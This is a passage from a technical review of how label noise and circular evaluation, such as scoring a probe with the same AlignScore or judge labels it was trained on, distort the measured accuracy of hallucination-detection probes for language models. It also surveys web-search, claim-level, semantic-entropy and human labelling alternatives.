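| Random flip | 57.8% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Weak supervision makes the few-shot detector look almost 20 points more accurate than it is. The detector is a version of the judge that supplied the labels, so it repeats most of the judge's mistakes, and the noisy test labels count those mistakes as correct.

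Random flips have a predictable effect. If a detector is right with probability $A$ and a fraction $e$ of the test labels is flipped independently, its measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,A + e\,(1-A)$$

For the plain judge, with $A = 0.749$ and $e = 0.15$, the formula gives 67.4%, close to the 66.4% in the table. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector fell further than the formula predicts. The paper chooses the cut-off that maximises F1 only for these two detectors, so the noisy labels probably shifted their cut-offs as well.

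With dissenting-worker labels, the judge's measured accuracy was 72.4%, well above 67.4%. The paper suggests that human disagreement falls mostly on borderline answers. The detectors are often wrong on those, so changing the labels makes some of their errors look correct, as well as the reverse. Random flips mostly fall on easy answers, where they make a correct detector appear wrong. The same amount of label noise can therefore affect a test quite differently depending on which answers are mislabeled.

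### A detector that random flips hardly changed

A second experiment from May 2026 seems to show that label noise is harmless. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande et al., 2026) introduces the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which uses the entropy of the language model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one token, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Hallucinated answers tend to have higher entropies.

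CES first takes answers labelled "good" and pools the entropies of all their tokens. The reference curve $F(z)$ is the share of these tokens with an entropy of at most $z$. A new answer with average entropy $\bar{h}$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ then gets the score

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

If 60% of the reference tokens have entropy below the answer's average and 95% have entropy below the answer's maximum, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75.

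Villani and colleagues ran ten language models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers per combination. They flipped between 0.1% and 50% of the labels that select the reference answers, repeated each condition 30 times, and did not flip any test labels. The median AUROC was 0.6531 without flips and 0.6530 with half the labels flipped. They conclude that researchers can use LLM judges as labellers without a meaningful loss.

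This conclusion goes too far, because CES makes almost no use of its labels. The version without labels, which builds its curve from all the answers, also scored 0.6531. This is because $F$ never decreases as entropy rises, whichever answers it comes from. An answer with both a higher average and a higher maximum than another therefore scores at least as high under any reference curve. Wrong labels can change the order only of pairs in which one answer has the higher average and the other the higher maximum.

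A trained probe lacks this protection. If half of its labels are flipped at random, they contain no information and the probe's expected AUROC is 0.5. SATRMD also builds a reference from good answers, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, where the choice of answers determines which directions count as unusual. This may be why selection mattered so much more on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA.

Random label flips would do less harm than patterned errors even to a detector that depended on its labels, because they follow no pattern that it could learn. AlignScore's errors do follow patterns, so a test with random flips doesn't cover them. The CES test is also limited because Villani and colleagues computed AUROC on the same 500 answers that supplied the reference curve, and because an LLM judge assigned the test labels, which could therefore contain errors even when none were flipped.

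### Correcting labels, and changing what they measure

Researchers sometimes discover errors in their labels after training. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solve hard mathematics problems. Their main probe uses the hidden states at each step of the written reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They trained it on 144,000 solutions per model, which an automatic grader had marked right or wrong.

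The grader systematically marked some correct answers as wrong. It rejected "true" when the reference was "yes", and it rejected correct answers to true-or-false questions when the reference coded the answer as a letter. Subhnil and colleagues corrected these labels and recalculated their results. The largest change was in the probe's miss rate, the share of wrong solutions that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right. On problems that the 8B model almost never solved in its sampled attempts, the miss rate fell from 0.797 to 0.779. AUROC rose by at most 0.004.

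Some of the "misses" had thus been correct answers that the probe rated highly and the grader rejected. The corrections left the main findings intact, which is reassuring about this test but gives little evidence about training, because the probes were trained on the uncorrected labels and the paper reports no retraining with the corrected ones. A more drastic check was to remove every problem with a yes/no or letter reference. This eliminated 47% of the 4B model's wrong solutions, so the format in which the grader made its mistakes was common, even though correcting them changed little.

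Changing what the labels measure had a far larger effect. Subhnil and colleagues distinguish two types of wrong solution. In a near miss, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they tested. In a ruined solution, hardly any sampled continuation succeeded after one bad step. For the 8B model, the probe trained on final answers gave the ruined solution a higher chance of being correct in 76% of random pairs of one ruined solution and one near miss.

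A second probe read the same layers but was trained on different targets. For wrong solutions, its target at each step was the share of continuations sampled from that point that reached the right answer. This probe scored the ruined solution higher in only 40% of pairs, reversing the first probe's order. The labels may not fully explain the reversal, because the probes also differed in how they combined the steps and in their training schedules. Still, both orders could be read from the same hidden states, and the probes could disagree even if neither set of labels contained mistakes.

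Part of what the main probe learned was also available without hidden states. The probe's AUROC was about 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences and the position of the final answer, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

### Probes on new datasets

A probe that has learned superficial features of its training data should do worse on other data. The SATRMD experiments test this with answers by Llama 8b. In one setting, each detector was trained and tested on the same dataset. In the other, it was trained on 400 answers from each of the ten remaining datasets. The training target was AlignScore in both settings. The table gives PRR in the first setting, then in the second. The quality measure is AlignScore, except on MMLU, a multiple-choice dataset, where it is accuracy.

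| Test dataset | SAPLMA | SATRMD with answer probability | Answer probability alone (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.313 → 0.075 | 0.408 → 0.314 | 0.218 |
| MedQUAD | 0.490 → 0.129 | 0.575 → 0.304 | 0.356 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.112 → 0.009 | 0.353 → 0.122 | 0.277 |
| SciQ | 0.388 → 0.091 | 0.542 → 0.598 | 0.582 |
| MMLU | 0.481 → −0.097 | 0.816 → 0.681 | 0.405 |

SAPLMA, the feedforward probe on raw hidden states, lost most of its usefulness in every test. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, even SATRMD performed worse than a score that needs no training.

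These falls cannot be attributed to AlignScore's errors, because the kind of text and the mix of training data changed between the two settings. The labels may have changed too, since in the first setting SATRMD selected good answers on SciQ and MMLU by exact match. If AlignScore labels were the main problem, SATRMD's PRR should have fallen on SciQ as well, but it rose.

Probes trained on human labels fail in the same way. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth, in which people marked the hallucinations in answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data, and tested them on SQuAD. For Llama 2-7B, AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514 for a linear probe, from 0.749 to 0.552 for SAPLMA, and from 0.732 to 0.516 for ReDeEP, a more elaborate method based on attention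 and internal activations. A change of data can therefore reduce a probe to near chance even when its training labels contain no scorer errors.

The high scores on RAGTruth itself came partly from a shortcut. Llama 2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the data descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data description and nothing else, and it reached an AUROC of 0.712 without looking at the output. A probe can easily learn this rule because the data are in JSON, which is a distinctive format. They trained a linear probe to recognise that format from the last token's hidden state, and it did so perfectly. Within single tasks, where the shortcut is useless, the linear probe for hallucinations reached only 0.638 to 0.690.

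With human labels, a probe that relies on recognising the task at least uses a real difference in how often the model hallucinates. AlignScore's error rates also differ between kinds of text, so its labels could create a difference between tasks where none exists, or hide a real one. A probe that recognises the task would then predict the labels well for the wrong reason.

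## Can a test scored by the same metric reveal the errors?

A test scored by the same metric can show that a probe has failed to learn its labels, but not that the labels were wrong. When AlignScore supplies both the training targets and the test labels, a probe scores higher for repeating AlignScore's mistakes than for avoiding them. Testing on new answers doesn't help, because AlignScore makes the same kinds of mistake when it labels them. Much of the evidence for SATRMD has this design, with AlignScore as both the regression target and the quality score used to compute the PRR.

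How misleading the result is depends on whether the probe's scores are related to the label errors in the test set.

### Label errors unrelated to the probe's score

Suppose AlignScore wrongly flags some good answers and misses some hallucinated ones. If a probe scores the wrongly flagged answers like other good answers, and the missed ones like other hallucinated answers, the errors pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5. They do so by the same proportion for every probe that meets these conditions.

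To see why, let $A$ be the true AUROC, $u$ the share of answers labelled "hallucinated" that are actually good, and $v$ the share of answers labelled "good" that are actually hallucinated. The measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled "hallucinated" with a random one labelled "good". Each label may be right or wrong, so there are four cases.

| Answer labelled "hallucinated" | Answer labelled "good" | Share of pairs | Chance that the probe scores the first one higher |
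|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Good | $(1-u)(1-v)$ | $A$ |
| Good | Good | $u(1-v)$ | 0.5 |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | $(1-u)v$ | 0.5 |
| Good | Hallucinated | $uv$ | $1-A$ |

Santilli and colleagues multiply each share by its chance and add up the results. Their sum simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (1-u-v)\,(A - 0.5)$$

If 400 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a scorer with a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.1 labels 360 hallucinated answers and 180 good ones "hallucinated", so $u$ is 180/540, or 0.33. It labels 420 good answers and 40 hallucinated ones "good", so $v$ is 40/460, or 0.09. The factor $1-u-v$ is then 0.58, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.35, or about 0.70.

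With the same probe and scorer, the measured AUROC would be lower on data with fewer hallucinations. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, $u$ would rise to 0.75 and the measured AUROC would fall to 0.58. A difference in measured AUROC between two datasets may therefore reflect how often the language model hallucinates on each, even if the probe works equally well on both.

The probes keep the same order as long as $u + v$ is below 1. In the example with 400 hallucinated answers, a weaker probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.67, still below the stronger probe's 0.70. But the gap between the two probes shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, so a researcher needs roughly three times as many test answers to detect it.

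Even a perfect probe would reach an AUROC of only 0.79 in this example. A measured value clearly above that limit would be evidence that the probe's scores and the label errors are related. But this check requires estimates of $u$ and $v$, which AlignScore can't supply.

### Label errors that the probe repeats

Suppose a probe reproduces every label in the same example, right or wrong. Its measured AUROC is 1, but its true AUROC is 0.80, because it flags 90% of the hallucinated answers and 30% of the good ones. The test therefore ranks this copy of the scorer far above the perfect probe, whose measured AUROC is 0.79. PRR has the same problem. If AlignScore is the quality score, the "oracle" in the formula is a detector that ranks answers exactly as AlignScore does, so a probe that predicts AlignScore perfectly gets the maximum PRR of 1.

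Results on real data suggest how large the gap could be. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty estimators on answers by Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, and included AlignScore for comparison. On RAGTruth's human labels, AlignScore had an average AUROC of 0.71 with the answer as the claim, while the number of tokens in the answer reached 0.69. A probe that reproduced AlignScore exactly would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on AlignScore's own labels and 0.71 on the human ones.

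A probe can benefit from copying the scorer only partly. The scorer in the earlier length example misses 10% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of good short answers and 50% of good long ones. The next table compares three probes on this scorer's labels, assuming that half of all answers are long and that 30% of answers at each length are hallucinated.

| Probe | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
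|---|---|---|
| Detects only length | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Detects hallucinations fairly well and ignores length | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Detects hallucinations perfectly | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The length detector uses no information about hallucinations but still scores higher than the useful second probe. A probe that ignores length would need a true AUROC above 0.80 to outscore it on these labels. Label errors can also lower a detector's measured AUROC more than unrelated errors would, if the detector tends to give low hallucination scores to the good answers that the scorer wrongly flags.

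### Shared biases in detectors that were never trained

Detectors that use no labels can also share a scorer's biases. An answer's total probability falls with every token, and ROUGE-L's F1 version gives long answers lower scores when the reference is short. A detector based on answer probability will therefore score long answers low, as ROUGE-L does, even when they are correct.

In an April 2025 study, Santilli and colleagues tested how much such biases matter by keeping the answers and detectors fixed and changing only the metric that decided which answers were correct. Three of the seven metrics count shared words (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the word-overlap score used for SQuAD), and two compare vectors (BERTScore and SentenceBERT). The other two were an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, and AlignScore with a cut-off of 0.5. The answers came from four open models, each with about seven billion parameters,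 on four question-answering datasets.

The detectors' ranking changed with the metric, and answer probability, perplexity and the trained probes moved most relative to each other. Two baselines that only counted an answer's tokens or characters were competitive with real detectors under the word-overlap and vector metrics. They came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge, the two metrics that agreed most closely with the human annotators. AlignScore, the LLM judge and the recall version of ROUGE-L gave more stable rankings than the other metrics.

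AlignScore's agreement with the annotators stayed high across cut-offs and datasets, whereas that of SentenceBERT and the F1 version of ROUGE-L depended heavily on the cut-off. At some cut-offs, these two metrics gave nearly every answer the same label, and their agreement with the annotators was then no better than chance.

This is good evidence that length doesn't bias tests with AlignScore labels when the answers are short. But the language models were told to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", so the study doesn't show what happens with biographies or summaries. All 450 answers that people judged came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Length is also only one possible shared cause, and Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another, since they can make a language model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

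The study trained one linear probe on the Qwen judge's verdicts and another on labels from the recall version of ROUGE-L. The Qwen judge was also one of the seven test metrics, so the first probe's test was circular under that judge but not under the other six. Neither probe was trained on AlignScore labels, so AlignScore's good results here come from testing detectors that could not have learned its mistakes.

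A shared bias may also explain some results in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. They measured the quality of translations with AlignScore and with COMET, a metric trained to rate translations. No detector clearly won when they used COMET, but when they used AlignScore, the clear winners were detectors that sample several translations and compare their meanings with an NLI model. AlignScore was also trained on NLI data, so it may make similar mistakes to those detectors. Alternatively, AlignScore may capture differences in meaning that COMET misses. We would need human ratings of the same translations to tell which explanation is right.

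Another result suggests that NLI isn't the main reason for these detectors' success. On the longest outputs across all of the benchmark's tasks, the DegMat detector had a PRR of 0.63 by AlignScore when it compared samples by entailment, and 0.55 when it only counted shared words, which requires no NLI model.

### When judge labels replace ROUGE labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (August 2025) measures the effect of a biased test metric in more detail. It tests detectors on answers by Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to 3,600 to 4,200 questions from each of three datasets. It labels each answer twice, once using ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compares the answer with the reference and counts refusals as hallucinations.

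The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google search questions, with no example answers in the prompt. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's hidden states are.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
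| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Length is the best detector when scored by ROUGE-L and one of the worst when scored by the judge, while semantic entropy moves from fifth place to first. The abstract gives perplexity's drop as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower value. Relative to the ROUGE-L value, the drop is 31%. Perplexity loses about three quarters of its apparent advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

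Random errors in the ROUGE-L labels would have lowered the AUROCs, so they could not have produced this pattern. The judge's errors probably lower the second column somewhat, but they would have to be very large to explain a fall from 0.934 to 0.634. A simpler explanation is that the ROUGE-L labels mostly reflect answer length. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it, the F1 score is $2/(n+1)$ for an answer of $n$ words, so every answer of more than five words falls below the cut-off of 0.3. Mistral-7B answered only 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% according to the judge.

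A repetition experiment supports this explanation. Duplicating sentences within the answers added no information, but on NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the AUROC computed with ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

AUROC fell less with Llama. Averaged over the three datasets, it dropped from 0.790 to 0.643 for length but rose by about 0.01 for semantic entropy and perplexity. Including five example answers in the prompt also narrowed most of the gaps, probably because the models then imitated the short format of the references. No AUROC is below 0.5, which is odd because several detectors are close to it. The researchers may have reversed a detector's scores whenever it ranked answers backwards, which would make weak detectors look slightly better than they are.

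Length remained informative even with judge labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. So a probe that responds to length isn't necessarily repeating a labelling error. Length was also informative under RAGTruth's human labels. Agnimo and colleagues divided Llama 2-13B's answers into five groups by length and found hallucinations in 27% of the answers in the shortest group and 85% of those in the longest. Within the groups, token count was little better than chance, with average AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.57.

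Comparing answers of similar length shows what a detector adds beyond length. For Mistral-7B, the total probability of an answer stayed useful in all five length groups, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.75. For both Llama 2 models, its AUROC fell close to or below chance. This comparison removes the effect of length whichever labels are used, but not other errors that a probe and its labels share.

*The Illusion of Progress* tests SummaC, the source of AlignScore's aggregation rule, but not AlignScore itself, so it provides little evidence of how far AlignScore labels would distort a test. With no examples in the prompt, SummaC's scores predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of about 0.78 for both models, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE-L. An entailment-based metric therefore doesn't necessarily match a judge's labels better than a word-overlap metric does, even one with a severe length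 bias.

### Tests that break the circle

A test can reveal AlignScore's errors only if its labels don't repeat them. The most direct way to get such labels is to have people check a random sample of the monitored model's answers without seeing the scores from AlignScore or the probe. If a probe trained on AlignScore does about as well on these labels as on AlignScore's, it has probably learned more than AlignScore's errors. If its AUROC is much lower on the human labels, and a probe trained on other labels shows no similar drop, a likely cause is that the probe shares AlignScore's errors.

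The sample has to be random. *The Illusion of Progress* compares its two labellers, the judge and ROUGE-L, with human verdicts on 200 answers. The judge agrees with people far better (0.72 against 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers chose answers to highlight conflicts between the labellers, so these figures don't show how accurate either is on ordinary answers. The paper's appendix must be wrong to describe all 200 as conflicts, because two labellers who disagreed on every answer would have recalls that add up to 1, and these each have a recall of 0.957.

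Human annotators must also judge the property the probe is meant to detect. Santilli and colleagues asked theirs whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, told them not to use outside knowledge, and allowed extra details that didn't change or contradict the reference's meaning. Under those rules, the earlier answer that places the Mona Lisa in London should pass. It should also pass AlignScore when the reference is the claim. A probe could therefore ignore false additions and still do well on both sets of labels. These human labels can reveal errors in how AlignScore compares two texts, but not errors that come from using a reference that is too short.

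A second automatic metric is cheaper and can reveal a disagreement, as in the conflicting results for TAD, but it can't show which metric is right.

Agreement between two metrics is also hard to interpret, because they may make the same mistakes. MiniCheck-RBTA would be a poor check on AlignScore, since it is AlignScore's encoder with further training. An LLM judge is more independent of AlignScore, unless it also sees only a short reference and counts every addition as a hallucination. If the probe was trained on the same judge's labels, the judge is not independent of the probe, and this kind of overlap greatly inflated a detector's measured accuracy on TRIVIA+.

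When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model, the comparison of detectors hardly changed. On long answers, the Qwen judge flagged fewer responses but ranked them in much the same order. This suggests that the results don't depend on the choice of judge, though both judges could still make the same errors. The direction of AlignScore's comparison, meaning which text it treats as the claim, made a larger difference. On short factual questions, AlignScore predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.90 when the reference was the claim and 0.82 when the answer was. On RAGTruth, using the answer as the claim worked better, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.56 for the reference. Training a probe on AlignScore labels from one direction and testing it on labels from the other makes the test somewhat less circular, but one of the two sets of labels is likely to be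 much worse for the task.

Another test changes the answers instead of the labeller. A researcher can take correct answers and repeat a sentence, add a true detail or insert a stock phrase such as "the document discusses", then run the probe on both versions. These edits don't make the answers false, so the score from a probe for factual errors should barely change. Replacing a correct name or date with a wrong one should raise the score. The researcher knows whether each edit made the answer false, so the test doesn't need AlignScore. However, the edited text may differ from anything the language model would write, so a probe that passes could still fail on the model's own mistakes.

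## Which other labels can be used, and how can any of them be checked?

Instead of comparing answers with references, a researcher can have a language model check names and dates on the web, label a long text claim by claim, measure how much repeated answers vary, or pay people to mark errors. Some of these labels avoid the false positives that short references cause, but all except the human labels depend on an automatic judge. To find out how often any labeller is wrong, the researcher needs careful human labels for a random sample of the outputs it labels.

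### Checking names and dates on the web

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labels individual entities in long answers, such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. The labels aim at factual correctness. They are based on evidence from web searches, so a true detail can count as correct even if no reference text mentions it.

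1. A language model answers a prompt that asks for as many specific details as possible. The prompts come from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking questions, and from a new set about ten times larger that adds biographies, court cases and requests for citations.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet extracts the entities from the answer, searches the web and labels each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity has to be correct in its sentence, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery should fail.
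3. A program discards any entity that doesn't match the answer word for word, because Claude occasionally annotates text that isn't there.
4. Entities with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated, and every token in an entity gets that entity's label.

Step 4 builds in some false positives, since a true but obscure detail that no search confirms counts as hallucinated. It also gives the wrong label to some tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, but all the tokens get the label 1. The training loss therefore combines a term for single tokens with a term for whole entities:

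$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{CE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{CE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $y_i$ and $p_i$ are the label and the probe's output for token $i$, and $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis to the highest-scoring token in each entity. If the tokens of a hallucinated entity score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, its loss in the second term is 0.11, because that term uses only the highest score. If the entity is supported, the same scores give a loss of 2.30.

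Obeso and colleagues checked the labels in three ways. In the most direct check, a person who had not seen Claude's verdicts searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities and reached the same verdict as Claude on 84% of them.

For a larger check, they had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as dialogue and plant errors in them. Across 100 texts, the pipeline found 729 of 904 planted errors, missing 19.4%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Both error rates are lower than AlignScore's averages of 37% and 22% on human-labelled claims, but the tasks differ, and facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to confirm.

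Claude gave the right verdict on every planted error it annotated, and the 175 it missed were all errors it hadn't picked out as entities. In training, such errors are treated as correct background text, though at a tenth of the weight. In the tests on long answers, Obeso and colleagues compute AUROC only over annotated entities, so a probe's score doesn't drop when it misses hallucinations that Claude overlooked.

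The remaining check replaced the annotator with Claude Opus 4, which relabelled 224 test answers. The AUROC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 0.910 to 0.923, and that of the Llama-3.3-70B probe from 0.933 to 0.941. The choice between the two annotators hardly affects these scores, but both come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

### How well the web-trained probes work

On LongFact answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.714 for semantic entropy. Adding LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the language model's layers, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.905. Unlike a plain linear probe, the adapters can also change what the model writes. The test labels came from the same pipeline as the training labels, so the probes may have scored well partly by repeating the pipeline's errors.

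Two other tests, which didn't use the web labels, show that the probes had learned something about correctness beyond those labels' quirks. On mathematics problems, where an LLM judge marked the final answers, the linear probe for the 70B model reached 0.864 and semantic entropy 0.793. For the 8B model, the two methods were about equal. In a test on short factual questions, the system stopped answering whenever any token's probe score exceeded 0.5. The 70B model's accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it answered only 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, so the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell by more than half, from 21% to 10%.

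These labels are expensive, and labels for short trivia answers can't fully replace them. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. But the same labels can be used for several models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

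Entity labels are less suited to false statements about real things. For example, a text may give the wrong decade for a chemist joining an academy, even though both the chemist and the academy exist. Claude sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs what counts as an entity.

### Labelling whole claims

Claim-level labels cover such errors more naturally. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini split long answers into short claims that make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. An automatic verifier then searched either the web or Wikipedia for evidence. A language model read each claim separately, and the probe learned to predict the verifier's verdict from the hidden state of the claim's last token.

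Han and colleagues measured a cost of about $6.60 per 1,000 claims for the web-search version, two thirds of it for the searches. They assume that the verifier's verdicts are correct.

Their main test is less circular than most because the training and test labels come from different verifiers. They trained the probes on 1,508 to 4,469 claims on varied topics, labelled through web searches, and tested them on claims from 30 biographies, labelled with Wikipedia. AUROC ranged from 0.726 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.758 for Llama 3.1 405B. A probe couldn't have reached these values by learning mistakes unique to the web-search verifier, but the two verifiers may share some mistakes.

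Han and colleagues also tested the probes on existing human labels for biographies by three other systems. The Llama 3.1 8B probe scored 0.732 on biographies by InstructGPT, 0.698 on those by ChatGPT and 0.628 on those by PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, compared with 0.736 on its own model's biographies with Wikipedia labels. The InstructGPT result is encouraging, since a probe that had mostly learned its labeller's errors should have done much worse on human labels. The weaker results are harder to interpret because both the text and the labels changed.

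The detectors in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* use cheaper claim labels. GPT-4o splits the text into claims and labels each one as supported, unsupported or unknown, using "unknown" for claims too general to check. It writes out its reasoning before reducing its answer to one word. The paper describes no search step, so the labels seem to rest on what GPT-4o learned in training. Labelling 3,300 biographies cost about $100. That is $1.70 per 1,000 claims for Mistral 7B's biographies and $1.20 for Gemma 2 9B's, which contained more claims.

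The prompts are about fairly famous people, which should help a judge that works from memory. But if GPT-4o has learned a false date, it will probably label that date as supported.

The paper measures its detectors by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the share of claims that are hallucinated, which was 0.29 for Mistral's biographies. The paper's own detector scored 0.66 and SAPLMA 0.54. After training only on biographies, the paper's detector also scored well above chance on seven other subjects, for example 0.47 on films, where chance was 0.10. GPT-4o also supplied the test labels, so these results can't reveal its labeling errors.

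### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy needs neither a reference nor a search. The language model answers the same question several times, and a judge puts answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

If seven of ten answers name Paris, two name London and one names Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Calculating it for every new question is slow, but a probe can learn to predict it from a hidden state. According to Obeso and colleagues, such probes are almost as accurate as the full method.

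As a training target, semantic entropy measures uncertainty rather than truth. A model that wrongly answers "London" all ten times gets 0, the same as a model that is always right. A question with many correct answers can cause the opposite error, high entropy for correct answers. This is a particular problem in long texts, where Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before an entity and sample ten continuations. After "She also worked with", ten different names could all be correct.

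The method still depends on an automatic judge, for which Obeso and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is usually easier than deciding whether either is true, but mistakes can have large effects. Their implementation merges all answers linked by a chain of matching pairs. If five answers name Paris and five name London, the entropy is 0.69. If the judge wrongly matches one Paris answer with one London answer, all ten answers merge into one group and the entropy drops to 0.

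### The error rate over repeated answers

Repeated answers can also provide a target that depends on correctness. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) trains probes to predict, from the prompt alone, how likely the model is to answer wrongly. A label from one answer is a crude target for this. If a model gets a question wrong 40% of the time, its most likely answer may still be correct, and the label would then be 0.

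They instead sample ten answers, check each one and use the share of wrong answers as the target. If the true error rate is $p$, the average of this estimate over many repetitions is also $p$, and its standard error with $N$ answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and ten answers, this is about 0.15. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same verdicts has a smaller variance.

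The comparison of the two targets covered five language models and three question-answering datasets. The error-rate target raised AUROC in 13 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, and the average gain across all 15 was 0.027. In the other two, the results were identical to four digits, which is surprising for probes trained on different targets. When the probe also received the model's answer as input, the error-rate target brought no consistent gain.

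Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs a reference answer for every question. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference, or if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.6 and its NLI-based similarity is above 0.85. Sampling more answers doesn't correct the errors this rule makes. If the rule rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, as in the earlier noise example, a question with a true error rate of 0.4 gets an average target of 0.54. Miftakhova and Zaytsev acknowledge that systematic checking errors bias the target.

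### Human labels, and errors planted on purpose

Before these pipelines, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on hallucinations that people had marked. The labels cover 10,606 news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions generated by Llama 2-13B. Three annotators marked the shortest stretches of each output that would have to change to make it faithful to the supplied text. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

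Annotators agreed only moderately on whether an output contained any hallucination, even with a pilot round and detailed guidelines. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for conversations and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions.

The best probe agreed with the majority labels more closely than another professional annotator did, with an F1 of 0.75 on summaries compared with 0.55. The probe had learned from thousands of labels by the same group and may have picked up their conventions for doubtful cases, so its higher score doesn't prove that it was better at finding hallucinations. The annotator could look at those labels too, but is unlikely to have absorbed them all.

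CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether planted errors could replace natural ones. People edited the summaries to contradict their articles. For the other two tasks, the researchers changed the supplied information so an existing text no longer matched it. The table gives F1 for whole outputs. "Guessing" flags outputs at random, at the rate that gives the best F1 on separate validation data.

| Task | Trained and tested on natural errors | Trained on planted, tested on natural | Trained and tested on planted errors | Guessing on natural errors |
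|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on planted errors detected other planted errors almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on natural ones. For summaries, a smaller training set may explain part of the drop in performance, but for the other two tasks CH-Wang and colleagues used training sets of matching size. Planted errors are attractive because their labels are known in advance, but success on them is weak evidence of success on natural errors. The same caution applies to the 904 errors planted to test Claude's labels.

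The next table compares the alternatives. The human labels have no error rate of their own because they served as the standard.

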